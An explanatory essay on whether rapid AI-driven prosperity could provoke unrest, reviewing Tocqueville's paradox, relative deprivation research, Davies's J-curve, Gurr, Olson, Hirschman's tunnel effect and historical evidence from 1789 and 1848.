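# Could rapid material gains from AI provoke unrest through rising expectations and relative deprivation?

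## What is the claim that improvement can cause unrest?

Most people expect economic growth to calm politics. Citizens whose incomes rise have more to lose from disorder, and a government with a growing economy can afford more of what they want. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make whole societies unusually rich by doing more and more of the work people now do. On this view, that growth should make them easier to govern.

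The Tocqueville paradox is the claim that discontent can grow as conditions improve or as reform begins. Later writers generalized it from an argument by the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville. In *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789* (an English version of his 1856 book *The Old Regime*), he argued that the French overthrew their monarchy after the most prosperous reign in its history, and partly because of that prosperity. If the paradox applies to AI, large material gains could make people angry, either because they come to expect more than they get or because they see others get far more.

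### Unrest, and three routes to discontent

Unrest means collective action outside routine politics, such as mass protest, riots, political strikes, sabotage or rebellion. Backlash means organised opposition of any kind, including voting, lobbying and local planning fights as well as unrest. Residents who pack a council meeting to stop a data centre, a building full of the computers that run AI, are part of a backlash. If some of them later cut its power cables, that is also unrest. Legitimacy is people's belief that their rulers, and the rules those rulers apply, deserve obedience. A government can face considerable backlash without losing its legitimacy, and can also lose legitimacy years before anyone riots.

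Growth can leave people discontented in three ways that are easy to confuse. Imagine a woman who earns £40,000 a year in an economy that AI is making richer. Her employer might automate part of her job and cut her pay to £30,000. Or her pay might rise to £44,000 after politicians and companies led her to expect £60,000. Or it might rise to £44,000, as she expected, while the owners of the firm double their incomes.

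The paradox covers only her anger at missed expectations and at other people's larger gains, because in both cases she is better off than before. Her anger at a pay cut needs no special theory, even if national income rose in the same year. Average income can rise while many people get poorer, and a riot in such a country would look like an example of the Tocqueville paradox without being one.

### Prosperity under Louis XVI

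Tocqueville's case rests on the reign of Louis XVI, who became king in 1774. Tocqueville first argued that France had been getting richer, using administrative records and the reports of contemporaries. The 1786 contract under which private financiers collected taxes for the crown brought in fourteen million more than the 1780 contract. The English writer Arthur Young estimated that French maritime trade had doubled in twenty years and that Bordeaux traded more than Liverpool. Tocqueville judged that French prosperity had never grown faster since the Revolution than in the two decades before it, and that only the long peace of the nineteenth-century constitutional monarchy was comparable.

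The government had also softened. Tax law stayed as harsh as ever, but officials applied it gently, remitting taxes more often and seldom using violence against paupers. They also spent more on relief, including over 80,000 livres in the district of Upper Guienne in 1779. Over the same years, Tocqueville wrote, "public discontent grew fierce".

He then compared regions. Around Paris, in the Ile de France, peasants had stopped owing forced labour well before 1789. Under an ordinance of 1772, government commissioners visited each parish every year to assess the taille, a direct tax on only one class of taxpayer, in front of the people who had to pay it. In the west, near the mouths of the Loire, in the marshes of Poitou and on the heaths of Brittany, the old institutions had changed least. Yet the reformed region became a centre of the Revolution, while the unreformed west fought it longest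 and hardest. He concluded that the French "found their position the more intolerable the better it became".

This comparison covers only two regions, one of which contained the capital, so many things besides tax assessment could explain the contrast. It is also better evidence of which side people took than of how much unrest there was, since the west had its own civil war, against the new order. Judging whether Tocqueville was right about France takes more evidence than this chapter offers.

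Tocqueville's reasons are more useful than his geographical evidence. One is that people put up with an evil while it seems inevitable but find it unbearable once they can imagine escaping it, so he thought a bad government runs its greatest risk when it starts to reform. Another is that when a government removes some abuses, those that remain stand out. Louis XVI's small arbitrary acts therefore seemed harder to bear than Louis XIV's despotism. The brief detention of the playwright Beaumarchais caused more excitement in Paris than the dragonnades, in which Louis XIV had quartered soldiers on Protestant families to make them convert.

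Those two reasons require only reform, not growth. His point about hope does involve prosperity. By 1780, he wrote, nobody still thought France was in decline, and people came to believe that humanity could improve without limit. That prospect so dazzled them that they overlooked the advantages they already had.

The last reason is about money. The state had become the country's largest customer and its largest contractor for public works, so many more families lent to it, drew wages from it or speculated in its contracts. It still borrowed in secret and paid late. By 1789 it owed nearly 600 million francs to creditors who were almost all in debt themselves. None of these bad habits was new, and Tocqueville thought they had once been worse, but they now hurt far more households, which also had a stronger taste for comfort. Fundholders, traders and manufacturers, normally the strongest supporters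 of any existing government, became the most eager for reform.

The crown's unpaid debts do not fit the paradox neatly, because a lender who isn't repaid has suffered a real loss, even if the country around him is growing fast. The anger in Tocqueville's France came partly from hope and contrast, and partly from these losses.

### Comparison with other people

Tocqueville described the French as judging their lives mostly against what they hoped for, whereas Marx, in *Wage Labour and Capital* (1847), described a worker who judges his against his neighbours'. A small house satisfies its occupant as long as the houses around it are also small. Once a palace goes up next door, the house "shrinks to a hut", and if the palace then grows as fast as the house or faster, the occupant feels more and more cramped even as his own house grows. Marx was describing what he called "the most favorable case"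 for workers, in which capital grows, employers need more labour and wages rise.

The image depends on a distinction between two measures of pay. Real wages are the goods a worker's money will buy. Relative wages are labour's share of newly produced value, compared with capital's share. Suppose workers receive 50 of 100 units of new value and, some years later, 60 of 150. If prices are steady, their real wages have risen by a fifth, while their share has fallen from a half to two fifths. Economists today track a similar quantity for whole countries, the labour share, which is the part of national income paid to workers rather than owners of capital. Marx offered no evidence that a falling share makes people unhappy, and only asserted that the man in the little house would "always" feel worse.

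Survey evidence on comparison came a century later, from opinion research that the sociologist Samuel Stouffer ran for the US Army during the Second World War. The *Samuel Stouffer profile* (Toby, 2019) describes a survey that asked enlisted men whether an able soldier had a good chance of promotion. Men in the air corps were more pessimistic than military police, although airmen were more likely to be promoted. Better-educated soldiers were also more pessimistic than poorly educated ones, despite having better prospects. Stouffer attributed such answers to what he called "relative deprivation".

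Accounts differ on why the airmen were dissatisfied with promotion. Toby argues that education and a place in the air corps led men to hope for more promotion than they got. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, emphasize the reference group, the people with whom someone compares their own position. In their account, airmen compared themselves with the many similar men they knew who had already been promoted, not with the military police. The survey does not show which account is right because, as Smith and colleagues stress, Stouffer's team never measured relative deprivation and inferred it after seeing the results. The finding also concerns dissatisfaction with promotion, which is much milder than unrest.

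A second puzzle from the same research has the same weakness. Pettigrew (2015), in *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*, recalls that Black soldiers in southern camps were more satisfied than those in northern camps, despite the South's strict segregation. Stouffer reasoned that the soldiers were comparing themselves with nearby Black civilians, who were much worse off in the South than in the North.

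Psychologists have since defined relative deprivation more narrowly, as the judgment that one is worse off than a standard one feels entitled to, joined with anger or resentment. Pettigrew argues that it requires three steps. A person makes a comparison, concludes that they or their group come off worse, and then sees the disadvantage as unfair and resents it. Someone who believes that a rich neighbour deserves the palace, for example, can see the gap and feel no grievance.

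Feeling entitled to something is also different from expecting it. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which employees of a manufacturing company drew up two pay plans, one they expected and one they thought just, and the two differed significantly. The expectation gap can therefore be the difference between what people get and what they expect, or between what they get and what they feel entitled to. A government's failed promise is more likely to make people feel wronged than an economist's failed forecast, which may only disappoint them.

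The British sociologist W. G. Runciman gave the idea its most influential form in 1966. *Social Comparisons and Social Order* (Rose, 2006) summarises his view that a person is relatively deprived of something if they lack it, see others with it (or themselves at another time), want it, and think it feasible that they should have it. The feasibility condition is close to Tocqueville's point about escape, and researchers have disagreed about whether to keep it. *Relative Deprivation* (Walker and Smith, 2002) reports that the psychologist Faye Crosby cut the conditions to two, wanting something one lacks and feeling that one deserves it. If people resent missing a gain only when they think it is within reach, then raising hopes is dangerous in itself, but if feeling that they deserve it is enough, they can resent gains they never had any prospect of sharing.

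Runciman also separated personal from group relative deprivation. A nurse who earns less than the nurse beside her may feel personally deprived. If she thinks nurses as a group earn too little compared with doctors, she feels that her group is deprived, whatever her own salary. Smith and colleagues expect personal deprivation to lead to individual acts, such as taking a second job or stealing, and group deprivation to contribute to collective action, which makes group deprivation more relevant to unrest.

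Runciman thought the most deprived people were unhappy with both their group's position and their own place in it. Osborne (2013), in *Doubling down on deprivation*, looked for these doubly deprived people in two studies that clustered respondents by their patterns of answers, but did not find them. Personal deprivation was moderate in every cluster, and the clusters differed in how deprived people thought their group was.

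Runciman's survey of Britain in the early 1960s also gives a reason to doubt Marx's "always". People compared themselves with others in much the same situation, and few at the bottom thought that anyone was doing better than they were. He concluded that such narrow comparisons help people tolerate inequality. Rose cites a 1999 British survey in which people guessed the pay of shop assistants and factory workers fairly well but put the chairman of a large corporation at £125,000 a year, when the true figure was £555,000. People don't feel deprived by wealth they can't see. Rose asks whether television and the internet have widened people's comparisons since Runciman's day, and finds the research inconclusive. He also mentions a 1979 study by Harrop that found no link between narrow comparisons and satisfaction, and suggested that people may judge their position more by their own past than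 by their neighbours.

### Rising expectations in the Cold War

The phrase "revolution of rising expectations" became popular in the 1950s, in American debates about foreign aid. Johnston's *Revolution of Rising Expectations* ties it to the end of the European empires. Nationalist leaders in Asia, Africa and the Middle East had raised their followers' hopes during the struggle for independence, and once in power they kept promising industry, schools and health care. American officials worried about whether communism or capitalism would do more to satisfy those hopes. Expectations could rise much faster than living standards, so the phrase covers people whom politicians had promised a great deal but whose lives had barely changed. Strictly, these people fall outside the paradox that improvement can cause unrest, though they may be just as angry.

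In the 1960s social scientists extended the idea to revolutions in general and to the riots in American cities. Walker and Smith describe those riots as following a period of economic and political gains for minorities, which raised expectations faster than conditions improved. The political scientist James Davies developed a more exact model, the J-curve, and the economist Albert Hirschman developed another, the tunnel effect.

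The idea then lost favour. Johnston explains that most of the research inferred people's feelings from figures such as gross national product, and that when researchers asked people directly, they often found a weaker link to unrest than they had expected. The theory also didn't explain how angry individuals come to act together. Researchers who study revolutions therefore now examine the strength of state institutions, how well aggrieved groups can organise, and the cultural processes that turn a sense of injustice into collective action. Walker and Smith note that interest in relative deprivation returned in the 1990s, as scholars of social movements accepted that they could not explain who joins a movement without knowing how people interpret their grievances.

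## How can rising incomes leave people angrier?

Tocqueville and Marx both described people who grew more discontented as their circumstances improved, but neither worked out when such discontent should turn into revolt. Between 1962 and 1973, four social scientists in the United States tried to specify the conditions more exactly. James Davies's explanation requires a downturn after long growth. Mancur Olson's and Albert Hirschman's require no downturn, but some people must gain much more than others. Ted Gurr's requires neither, only that people come to feel they deserve more than they can get.

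### A short slump after long growth

Davies set out the J-curve in a 1962 article, *Toward a Theory of Revolution*. Marx had expected revolution when workers' conditions got worse, and Tocqueville thought it came as conditions improved. Davies combined the two ideas, arguing that revolution is most likely when a long period of economic and social progress ends in a short, sharp reversal.

For years people satisfy more of their needs and come to expect further improvement. They always want somewhat more than they have, but the gap stays small enough to tolerate. Then their position suddenly worsens. Davies counted dignity as well as income among people's needs, so the cause could be a recession or a new wave of repression. Expectations keep rising, at least for a while, and the gap soon becomes intolerable. On a graph, what people actually get climbs for a long time and then turns sharply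 down, like an upside-down J.

Suppose everyone in a country starts with an income of 100, and incomes grow 5% a year for ten years. Incomes then fall 5% a year for two years, while people still expect them to grow at the old rate.

| Year | Actual income | Expected income | Expectation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 10 | 163 | 163 | none |
| 11 | 155 | 171 | 10% |
| 12 | 147 | 180 | 18% |

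In year 12 people are 47% better off than when the growth began, but they have 18% less than they expected, a gap of 33 units of income. Even in this textbook case, about half the grievance is an ordinary cut in income, since people had about 16 of those units in year 10. The other 17 are growth they expected and never got.

The earlier growth still affects the size of the gap. If incomes had stayed at 100 for ten years and then fallen by 5% in each of the next two, people would have expected 100 and received 90. They would be far poorer than the people in the table, but their expectation gap would be only 10%.

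The result depends heavily on how slowly people revise their hopes. If everyone responded to the first bad year by expecting no more than the 155 they had that year, the gap in year 12 would be 5%. A long decline gives people time to adjust, so the theory works only if the reversal is short. Davies did not say how large a gap people will tolerate, which means that after any revolution, anyone can claim the gap was too large.

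Everyone in the example has the same income throughout. The J-curve therefore needs a downturn but no inequality.

### What people expect and what they can get

In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Gurr treated the J-curve as one case of a broader theory. He used "values" to mean whatever people want, including food, housing and work but also a say in politics and a respected place in society. Value expectations are the goods and conditions people believe they are entitled to, and value capabilities are the ones they think they can get and keep. Gurr called the gap between the two relative deprivation.

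Relative deprivation is the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. Both are beliefs, so the gap can grow without any change in income. If a firm abolishes its senior posts, a junior clerk there earns as much as before but loses the promotion he was counting on.

Gurr described three patterns. With suitable numbers, each of them produces the same 18% gap.

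| Pattern | What people feel entitled to | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Decremental | stays at 100 | falls from 100 to 82 |
| Aspirational | rises from 100 to 122 | stays at 100 |
| Progressive | rises from 100 to 180 | rises to 163, then falls to 147 |

Decremental deprivation is the kind of loss that wars and natural disasters cause. The Cold War phrase "revolution of rising expectations" describes aspirational deprivation, which also occurs when a minority starts to demand rights the majority already has. People are richer than they used to be only in progressive deprivation, so only that type fits the Tocqueville paradox.

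Progressive deprivation can happen without a slump and without anyone overtaking anyone else. If everyone's income grows by 3% a year for ten years while people feel entitled to 5%, they end up with 134 for every 100 they started with, more than 17% short of the 163 they feel entitled to. But people seem unlikely to go on feeling entitled to 5% through ten years of 3% unless somebody, such as a government seeking re-election, keeps promising it.

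Gurr used a theory from the late 1930s to explain how the gap can lead to violence. The psychologist John Dollard and his colleagues had proposed that frustration makes people aggressive, especially towards whoever they blame for it. Gurr added that the form of the violence depends on who feels deprived. If ordinary people feel strongly deprived and the elite does not, the likely result is turmoil, meaning loosely organised riots and strikes. If the elite feels deprived and ordinary people do not, the result tends to be a conspiracy, such as a coup. If both feel deprived, the country risks what he called internal war.

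Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, objected that his definition makes relative deprivation mean almost any discontent. It doesn't require comparison with other people, or even resentment, so "expectation gap" would be a better name. This breadth also makes the theory hard to refute, because rioters always have some grievance that an observer can describe afterwards as a gap between what they expected and what they could get.

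### Winners and losers from the same growth

In these examples everybody's income moves together, but growth is seldom so even. Olson (1963), an economist, built his argument in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* on this unevenness. He thought rapid development would often destabilize poor countries, partly because it would make many people poorer. He was answering American officials and scholars who held that economic development would make these countries stable and keep them out of communism.

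That sounds like a contradiction. A town of five people shows why it isn't one.

| | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| Farm labourer | 10 | 9 |
| Trader | 20 | 90 |
| Weaver | 30 | 15 |
| Shopkeeper | 40 | 28 |
| Landowner | 60 | 58 |
| **Average** | **32** | **40** |
| **Median (the middle income)** | **30** | **28** |

Average income has risen by a quarter, but four of the five people are poorer. The trader gained 70, while the others lost a total of 30. He could repay all their losses and still be 40 ahead, but growth alone doesn't ensure that he will.

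Olson gave three reasons why living standards might fall during rapid growth, according to *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an essay in The American Interest that borrows his title. First, a country that wants to grow fast has to invest more, which leaves less to consume in the meantime. Second, the gains may go to a few people while many others lose. Third, rapid growth often brings inflation, in which prices tend to rise faster than wages, so a family can earn more money but buy less with it. Some economists disputed that wages lag behind prices, but Olson was not persuaded. Countries with no experience of industrial unemployment were also unlikely to have much relief to offer people who lost out.

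The weaver has lost half his income, so his anger would be easy to understand. The trader's anger would be odder, and only his would fit the Tocqueville paradox, because he is the only person in the town who is better off. Olson thought that the newly rich are also apt to cause trouble, because they want power and social standing to match their money. The trader now earns more than the landowner, but the landowner may still run the town council and refuse to have him to dinner. Hirschman and Rothschild made a similar point about upwardly mobile people, who find that they are still excluded in other ways despite their wealth and conclude that they have not really risen.

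Suppose instead that the labourer's income had risen from 10 to 11. He would be better off but have a smaller share of the town's income, like Marx's householder beside the palace. Gains like this are one of nine ways Olson thought growth could unsettle a country. The political scientist Samuel Huntington listed them, and *Economic Development and Sociopolitical Destabilization* (Korotayev, Vaskin and colleagues, 2018) reproduces his list. Several of the other ways have little to do with income. Growth breaks up families, castes and classes, leaving more people without a settled place in society. It draws villagers into cities, where Olson expected agitation to be easier and ideas to spread faster. It also increases literacy and exposure to mass media, which raise people's hopes, and it makes them better at organising.

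Olson also considered people who lose money but gain relative to those around them, like the landowner, who lost only 2 while the shopkeeper lost 12. He reasoned that such people can exist in a growing economy only if the losers outnumber the winners. He also doubted that they would feel like winners, because research by the economist James Duesenberry suggested that people whose incomes have fallen try to keep spending as much as before.

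Official measures of inequality may miss much of this. Growth could enrich some of the poor and ruin some of the rich, making incomes more equal overall while still creating newly rich and newly poor people. Olson's mechanism needs uneven gains and losses, which can occur without rising inequality or a downturn. Olson saw no conflict with Davies over the downturn, since he was explaining why growth unsettles a country and Davies was explaining when revolutions break out.

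Olson wrote that it would be "absurd" to explain political instability by growth alone. He also expected his argument to fit rich countries much less well than poor ones, which seriously limits how far it can be applied to wealthy economies today. He thought it would fit the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand worst, because their institutions had developed amid constant change and become flexible. Some of his evidence was also weak, such as the growing Communist vote in postwar Czechoslovakia, where the government controlled the elections. An essay in The American Interest objects that very fast growth after 1945 helped to stabilise Japan and West Germany. The essay attributes this to clear rules, largely imposed by the victorious Allies. On that view, the pace of growth matters less than whether people accept the rules under which others get rich.

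### The two-lane tunnel

People often put up with uneven growth for years, which is puzzling if it makes them so angry. The economist Albert Hirschman had worked on development in the 1950s and remembered the hope in poor countries at the time as real. By 1973 Nigeria had fought a civil war and Pakistan had broken apart, and he wanted to explain both the earlier hope and these disasters.

Albert Hirschman asked readers to imagine a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. A driver in the left lane sees the right lane begin to move and cheers up, because he assumes his turn is coming. If only the right lane keeps moving, he begins to suspect cheating. Eventually he and the drivers around him are furious enough to break the rules and force their way into the right lane.

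Hirschman called the early good mood the tunnel effect. The driver in the stuck lane is pleased for his own sake, because he takes the other lane's movement as a sign that his will move soon, and for a while that hope outweighs his envy. The same reasoning applies in reverse when a neighbour loses her job in a recession. People who still have jobs seldom enjoy being richer than she is, because they worry that they will be next.

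Researchers looking for anger among slum-dwellers sometimes found this patience instead. In February 1961 a survey asked residents of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, the city's shanty towns, how their lives had changed over the previous five years. Nearly half said their own situation was worse, and three in ten said it was much the same. Yet most agreed that industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, mainly because friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found work. Hirschman and Rothschild also cite a Mexican political scientist who credited his country's long stability to a "hope factor". The unrest of 1968 and the Tlatelolco massacre ended that stability, but in 1971 another observer still found poorer Mexicans less disappointed than one might expect, because most of them probably knew somebody who had got ahead. Hirschman chose these scattered observations to illustrate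 his idea, so they show that such patience exists but not how common it is.

Patience runs out with time, even if nobody's income falls and nothing dramatic happens. This is how Hirschman distinguished his theory from the J-curve, and it makes the change hard to foresee. In a J-curve, economic statistics turn down before people revolt, but in the tunnel, rulers see a growing economy and a cheerful public and are "lulled into complacency". Hirschman thought the best early sign might be a change of vocabulary. In the 1950s economists called the booming cities of developing countries "growth poles", as if prosperity would spread out from them. During the 1960s critics began to accuse the same cities of "internal colonialism".

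He also offered a new reading of Stouffer's gloomy airmen, whom the army surveyed in 1944, late in the war. He suggested that if the army had surveyed them a few years earlier, the first rapid promotions might still have been giving hope to the men who had not been promoted.

### The mathematics of hope and envy

Michael Rothschild, also an economist, wrote a mathematical appendix to Hirschman's essay. It concerns two people, A, who is stuck, and B, who is getting ahead. A's contentment (U_A) depends on his own income, on B's income (Y_B) and on the income that A expects to have in future (E_A). When B's income rises slightly, A's contentment changes by

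**dU_A/dY_B = V₂ + V₃ × dE_A/dY_B**

V₂ is the direct effect on A of seeing B do well, which is negative if A is envious and positive if he is pleased for B. V₃ is how much A cares about his future income, and dE_A/dY_B is how much B's gain changes the income A expects for himself.

Suppose that each extra pound B earns lowers A's contentment by 0.1 units through envy, and that each pound A expects to earn in future raises it by 0.5 units. If A thinks B's extra pound means 40p for himself later, his contentment rises by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 units. If he comes to expect only 10p, the same pound for B lowers his contentment by 0.05 units. A's character and income are the same in both cases, and only his forecast is different. By the same formula, B's success would upset even a kind man if he thought it would come at his expense.

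Rothschild concluded from this that people can prefer a large gain for someone else to a small gain for themselves. Suppose a government can either give £1 to each of 20 people like A or give £20 to B. Suppose A cares equally about present and expected income, feels no envy, and expects to gain 10p in future for every pound B gains and 90p for every pound he gains himself. The £1 gift is then worth £1.90 to him (£1 now and 90p in expected future income). B's £20 is worth £2 to him in expected future income, so he would rather B had the money. Hirschman called this result a theoretical curiosity, but it illustrates why conspicuous gains for a few can please a crowd more than tiny gains for everyone.

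To model the change from hope to anger, Rothschild kept A's income fixed while B's grew at a steady rate, g. A at first hopes to share in B's gains, and the hope fades at a rate h. After t years A's contentment is

**a constant + (β + γη × e^(−ht)) × g × t**

Here β measures A's envy and is negative if he has any. The strength of his initial hope is γη, where γ is how much he cares about the future and η is how much he lets B's income shape his forecast of his own. The factor e^(−ht) starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as he loses hope, while B's lead, g × t, keeps growing. In the early years a growing lead multiplies a strong hope, so A's contentment rises. Later the lead is larger but little hope is left, and his contentment falls.

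If A feels no envy, his contentment peaks after 1/h years, where h is the rate at which his hope fades. If it fades at 10% a year, his contentment peaks in year 10 and then drifts back towards its starting level. If his envy equals a tenth of his initial hope, his contentment peaks just before year 8. After about 23 years he is less content than when B's rise began, and he keeps getting unhappier for as long as B pulls away.

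Faster growth for B makes A's early hope greater and his later disappointment steeper, but the peak comes in the same year because Rothschild assumes that hope fades at a fixed speed. People might well lose patience sooner when others get ahead quickly, or they might wait longer because the potential gain looks bigger, and the appendix doesn't show which.

Without envy, A's contentment never drops below where it began. Fading hope can disappoint him but not make him furious. The drivers in Hirschman's tunnel are furious because they suspect foul play, and the equation has no separate term for that suspicion.

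### How long patience lasts

Hirschman thought that the strength of the tunnel effect depends most on whether people identify with those who get ahead. If the people getting rich come from one ethnic group, religion or region, everyone else may decide almost at once that the winners are exploiting them. He thought this had probably happened in Nigeria and Pakistan. Local people also lose patience quickly when foreigners own the new industries and fill the best jobs, because they don't expect to join them. A shared experience such as a war or a revolution makes people more patient. Hirschman found it ironic that people who revolt to end one kind of inequality become unusually willing to tolerate a new one.

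A united country can therefore postpone the problem, but it may face a worse one later, because inequality has had longer to grow by the time people lose patience. Hirschman concluded that more homogeneous countries could be more prone to violent conflict, unless their leaders are unusually perceptive. He admitted that he had only deduced this and left it to historians to check.

How people explain others' success also matters. A man who thinks his neighbour was lucky can hope to be lucky next, but he has no such hope if he thinks the neighbour got ahead through family connections or official favours. (Hirschman was unsure about success through merit, which might lead others to defer, to envy or to work harder.) So people should be more tolerant of others' gains when many separate firms and buyers decide who prospers than when a central authority does. Hirschman and Rothschild extend the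 point to capitalist economies that come under the control of a few large companies. Even if wealth becomes no more concentrated, people who miss out may stop blaming bad luck and start blaming the system.

Strong families lengthen patience, since parents who expect to live with their grown-up children can wait for the gains to reach the next generation.

People may also be afraid from the start. The anthropologist George Foster had argued that many peasant communities believe there is only a fixed amount of wealth to go round. Someone who believes that will take a neighbour's good fortune as a warning of his own decline, and will be unhappy, in Hirschman's words, "not because he is envious, but because he is worried". Because he expects to lose something himself, his complaint is closer to one about a real loss than to one about other people's larger gains. An observer who saw only that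 he resented his rich neighbour could easily mistake his worry for envy. Hirschman thought that people's choice between hope and fear could be finely balanced, which is why he considered social conflict so difficult to forecast.

Durongkaveroj (2018), in *Tolerance for Inequality*, adds to the list, arguing that people disappointed by an earlier boom should be less patient, and that patience should run out faster when the same people keep benefiting. He also points out that the tunnel analogy leaves out people whom growth makes poorer from the beginning, such as workers whose employers cannot compete with cheap imports. These are Olson's losers, and there is no reason to expect them to feel hopeful even at the start.

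### Tests of the tunnel effect

Russia in the 1990s was a natural place to look for the tunnel effect, because the move from communism to markets had sharply increased inequality. Durongkaveroj reviews the results. Ravallion and Lokshin analysed a 1996 survey in which 72.3% of people agreed that the government must restrict the incomes of the rich. The figure was 84.5% among those who expected their own welfare to fall over the next year, and almost 50% among those who expected it to rise. Senik, using a survey that followed Russians from 1994 to 2000, found that people were more satisfied with life when their reference group's income was higher, as the tunnel effect implies. In a later study of several countries, she found the same pattern in eastern Europe, but in the west other people's higher incomes went with lower satisfaction.

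Evidence from China is similar. In a survey of 30,255 people, Cheung found that rural people were more satisfied with life where inequality was higher, but city people were not. He suggested that plans to urbanise the countryside gave rural people hope. Whyte and Im found that the Chinese public was more likely to regard inequality as fair in 2009 than in 2004, although the income gap had widened. People showed little anger towards the rich, but their desire for a government safety net had grown.

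This evidence supports the hopeful phase of Hirschman's theory much better than the angry phase. It shows that people who expect to rise are more tolerant of inequality, and that other people's success can be good news in a fast-changing economy. None of these studies followed the same people until they lost patience. Most cross-country studies find that people are less satisfied where inequality is higher, with no sign of a hopeful phase. Durongkaveroj notes that these cross-country comparisons may not be fair tests, because Hirschman was writing only about inequality created by growth, and inequality can also rise without growth.

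A post on the economics blog Conversable Economist suggests that Americans accepted rising inequality in the 1990s because the dot-com boom seemed to offer opportunities to everyone, then stopped accepting it in the 2000s. The post describes this as an unscientific impression. Chinese imports, opioid deaths and the Great Recession also directly harmed many Americans in the 2000s, so their anger need not have come from disappointed hope.

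The largest body of evidence concerns trust. *A New Old Macroeconomics of Social Cohesion* (Gangl, Giustozzi and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys that asked almost 920,000 people in 32 affluent, mostly European countries between 1980 and 2019 whether most people can be trusted. It compared their answers with national income per head and with the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it.

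People in more unequal countries were less trusting. Each additional Gini point went with about 1.5 percentage points fewer people who trusted others. But when Gangl and colleagues followed each country over time, they found that countries whose inequality had risen had not become less trusting, because they had usually become richer as well. Separating the two changes, the researchers estimated that a doubling of income per head raised the share of trusting people by about 7 points, while each extra Gini point lowered it by about half a point. Most of these countries had roughly doubled their incomes, and in almost none had inequality risen enough to cancel the benefit. The clear exception was Russia, where the Gini coefficient rose by more than 7 points after the early 1990s and income per head grew by only about 30%.

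These figures are evidence against any simple claim that unequal growth harms a society, but they are less reassuring when one compares people with the same level of education. Educated people are more trusting, and part of the apparent benefit of prosperity came from their growing numbers. With education held constant, doubling income raised trust by only about 4 points, and each additional Gini point lowered it by nearly a point. On those estimates, economic change since the 1980s had reduced trust in ten of the 15 long-established Western countries with data going back that far.

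Gangl and colleagues also looked for a tunnel effect, which they interpreted as inequality doing more damage in richer countries. The first estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With education held constant, the effect was stronger and significant, and each doubling of income increased the trust lost per Gini point by about half a point. This is a loose test of Hirschman's idea, because it measures how rich a country is, not how long people have been waiting for their turn. Distrust of strangers is also very different from anger at people who are getting ahead, let alone rioting. Even so, one result looks much like Hirschman's two lanes, since rising prosperity widened the trust gap between more and less educated people.

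## Have societies become less stable when conditions improved?

Many revolts have followed good times, but they support the Tocqueville paradox only if the rebels themselves had become better off and unrest is more common after improvement than at other times. Historians still disagree about whether the French rebels of 1789 had become better off.

### Was France prosperous before 1789?

Tocqueville judged French prosperity by tax contracts, trade and the impressions of travellers and officials, none of which covers what a working family could buy.

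Wage and price records from Paris, which cover the first twelve years of Louis XVI's reign, are much bleaker. Economic historians have calculated how many days a year a building labourer had to work to buy his family a fixed basket of basic goods, such as food, clothing, housing and heating. In London it usually took between 150 and 200 days, and labourers there worked at least 260. In Paris it often took more than 365, so a labourer's family had to go without part of the basket. Living costs in Paris stayed very high from about 1725 until the records end in 1786.

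These figures cover one trade in one city, and they leave out anything the labourer's wife and children earned. They also can't explain why the Revolution came when it did, since Parisian labourers had been struggling for generations.

*A rethinking of Labrousse's analyses of wheat price movements* (Boyer, Jaoul-Grammare and Rivot, 2020) compares two explanations the French historian Ernest Labrousse gave for the timing of the French Revolution. In 1933 he argued that grain prices and rents had risen for most of the eighteenth century while real wages fell. He argued that the Revolution broke out when the long-term rise in grain prices, the ordinary price cycle and the seasonal rise all peaked at almost the same time.

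By 1944 he had come to see rising farm prices as a sign of prosperity. He described a long boom that began in 1733, and argued that falling prices interrupted it from about 1778 until 1787 or perhaps 1791. The price of wine mattered most, because small peasants relied on selling wine for cash. When that price fell, they had less to spend, and sales dropped across the economy.

Labrousse's 1944 explanation of the French Revolution resembles Davies's J-curve, although the reversal Labrousse described lasted nine years or more and Davies's theory requires a short one. It also contradicts Tocqueville, since Labrousse believed that a slump lasted for most of Louis XVI's reign.

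Boyer and colleagues looked for sudden changes in three series of wheat prices between 1661 and 1789. The breaks they found came from extreme weather, as in 1709. They found none in 1734, near the start of Labrousse's boom, or in 1778. But wheat prices are a poor measure of prosperity, because high prices help farmers with grain to sell and hurt labourers who have to buy bread. The slump Labrousse described in 1944 also depended more on wine than on wheat.

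Growth that was real but uneven could reconcile much of this. Merchants in Bordeaux could grow rich while labourers in Paris went short, as Olson's argument implies. Tocqueville would then be right that France was getting richer, but poor labourers angry about their poverty wouldn't support his paradox. It requires that people who had gained also turned against the crown. His best candidates are the traders, manufacturers and fundholders, and even they had a real grievance over the crown's unpaid debts. The peasants around Paris are a weaker example, because his evidence of their improvement concerns how officials treated them, not what they earned. His argument that reform is dangerous is mostly unaffected, since it doesn't depend on incomes.

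### Food prices and the revolutions of 1848

In 1848 revolutions broke out across much of Europe within a few months, so researchers can compare many states at the same moment, which they can't do for 1789. Berger and Spoerer (2001), in *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848*, collected grain prices for 27 European states. Poor households at the time spent between two thirds and three quarters of their income on food, so a jump in grain prices had nearly the same effect as a pay cut.

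For each state, Berger and Spoerer forecast the next year's price from earlier prices, as a careful household might have done. They counted a price as a shock if it exceeded the forecast by more than ordinary fluctuations would explain. Their measure is therefore a kind of expectation gap, but one that came from a real loss. They counted a state as having a revolution if it had widespread political violence or if its government made sudden, substantial constitutional reforms to prevent such violence.

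| | Revolution in 1848 | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Grain-price shock in 1845–47** | 20 states | 1 (Norway) |
| **No shock** | 1 (Denmark) | 5 (England, Finland, Russia, Spain, Sweden) |

The price of wheat peaked 59% above its 1838–45 average in France, compared with 17% in England and under 8% in Sweden. Berger and Spoerer also estimated that the probability of revolution rose by about 21 percentage points when the price went from its forecast level to one standard error above it. The second standard error added another 46 points, and the third another 23.

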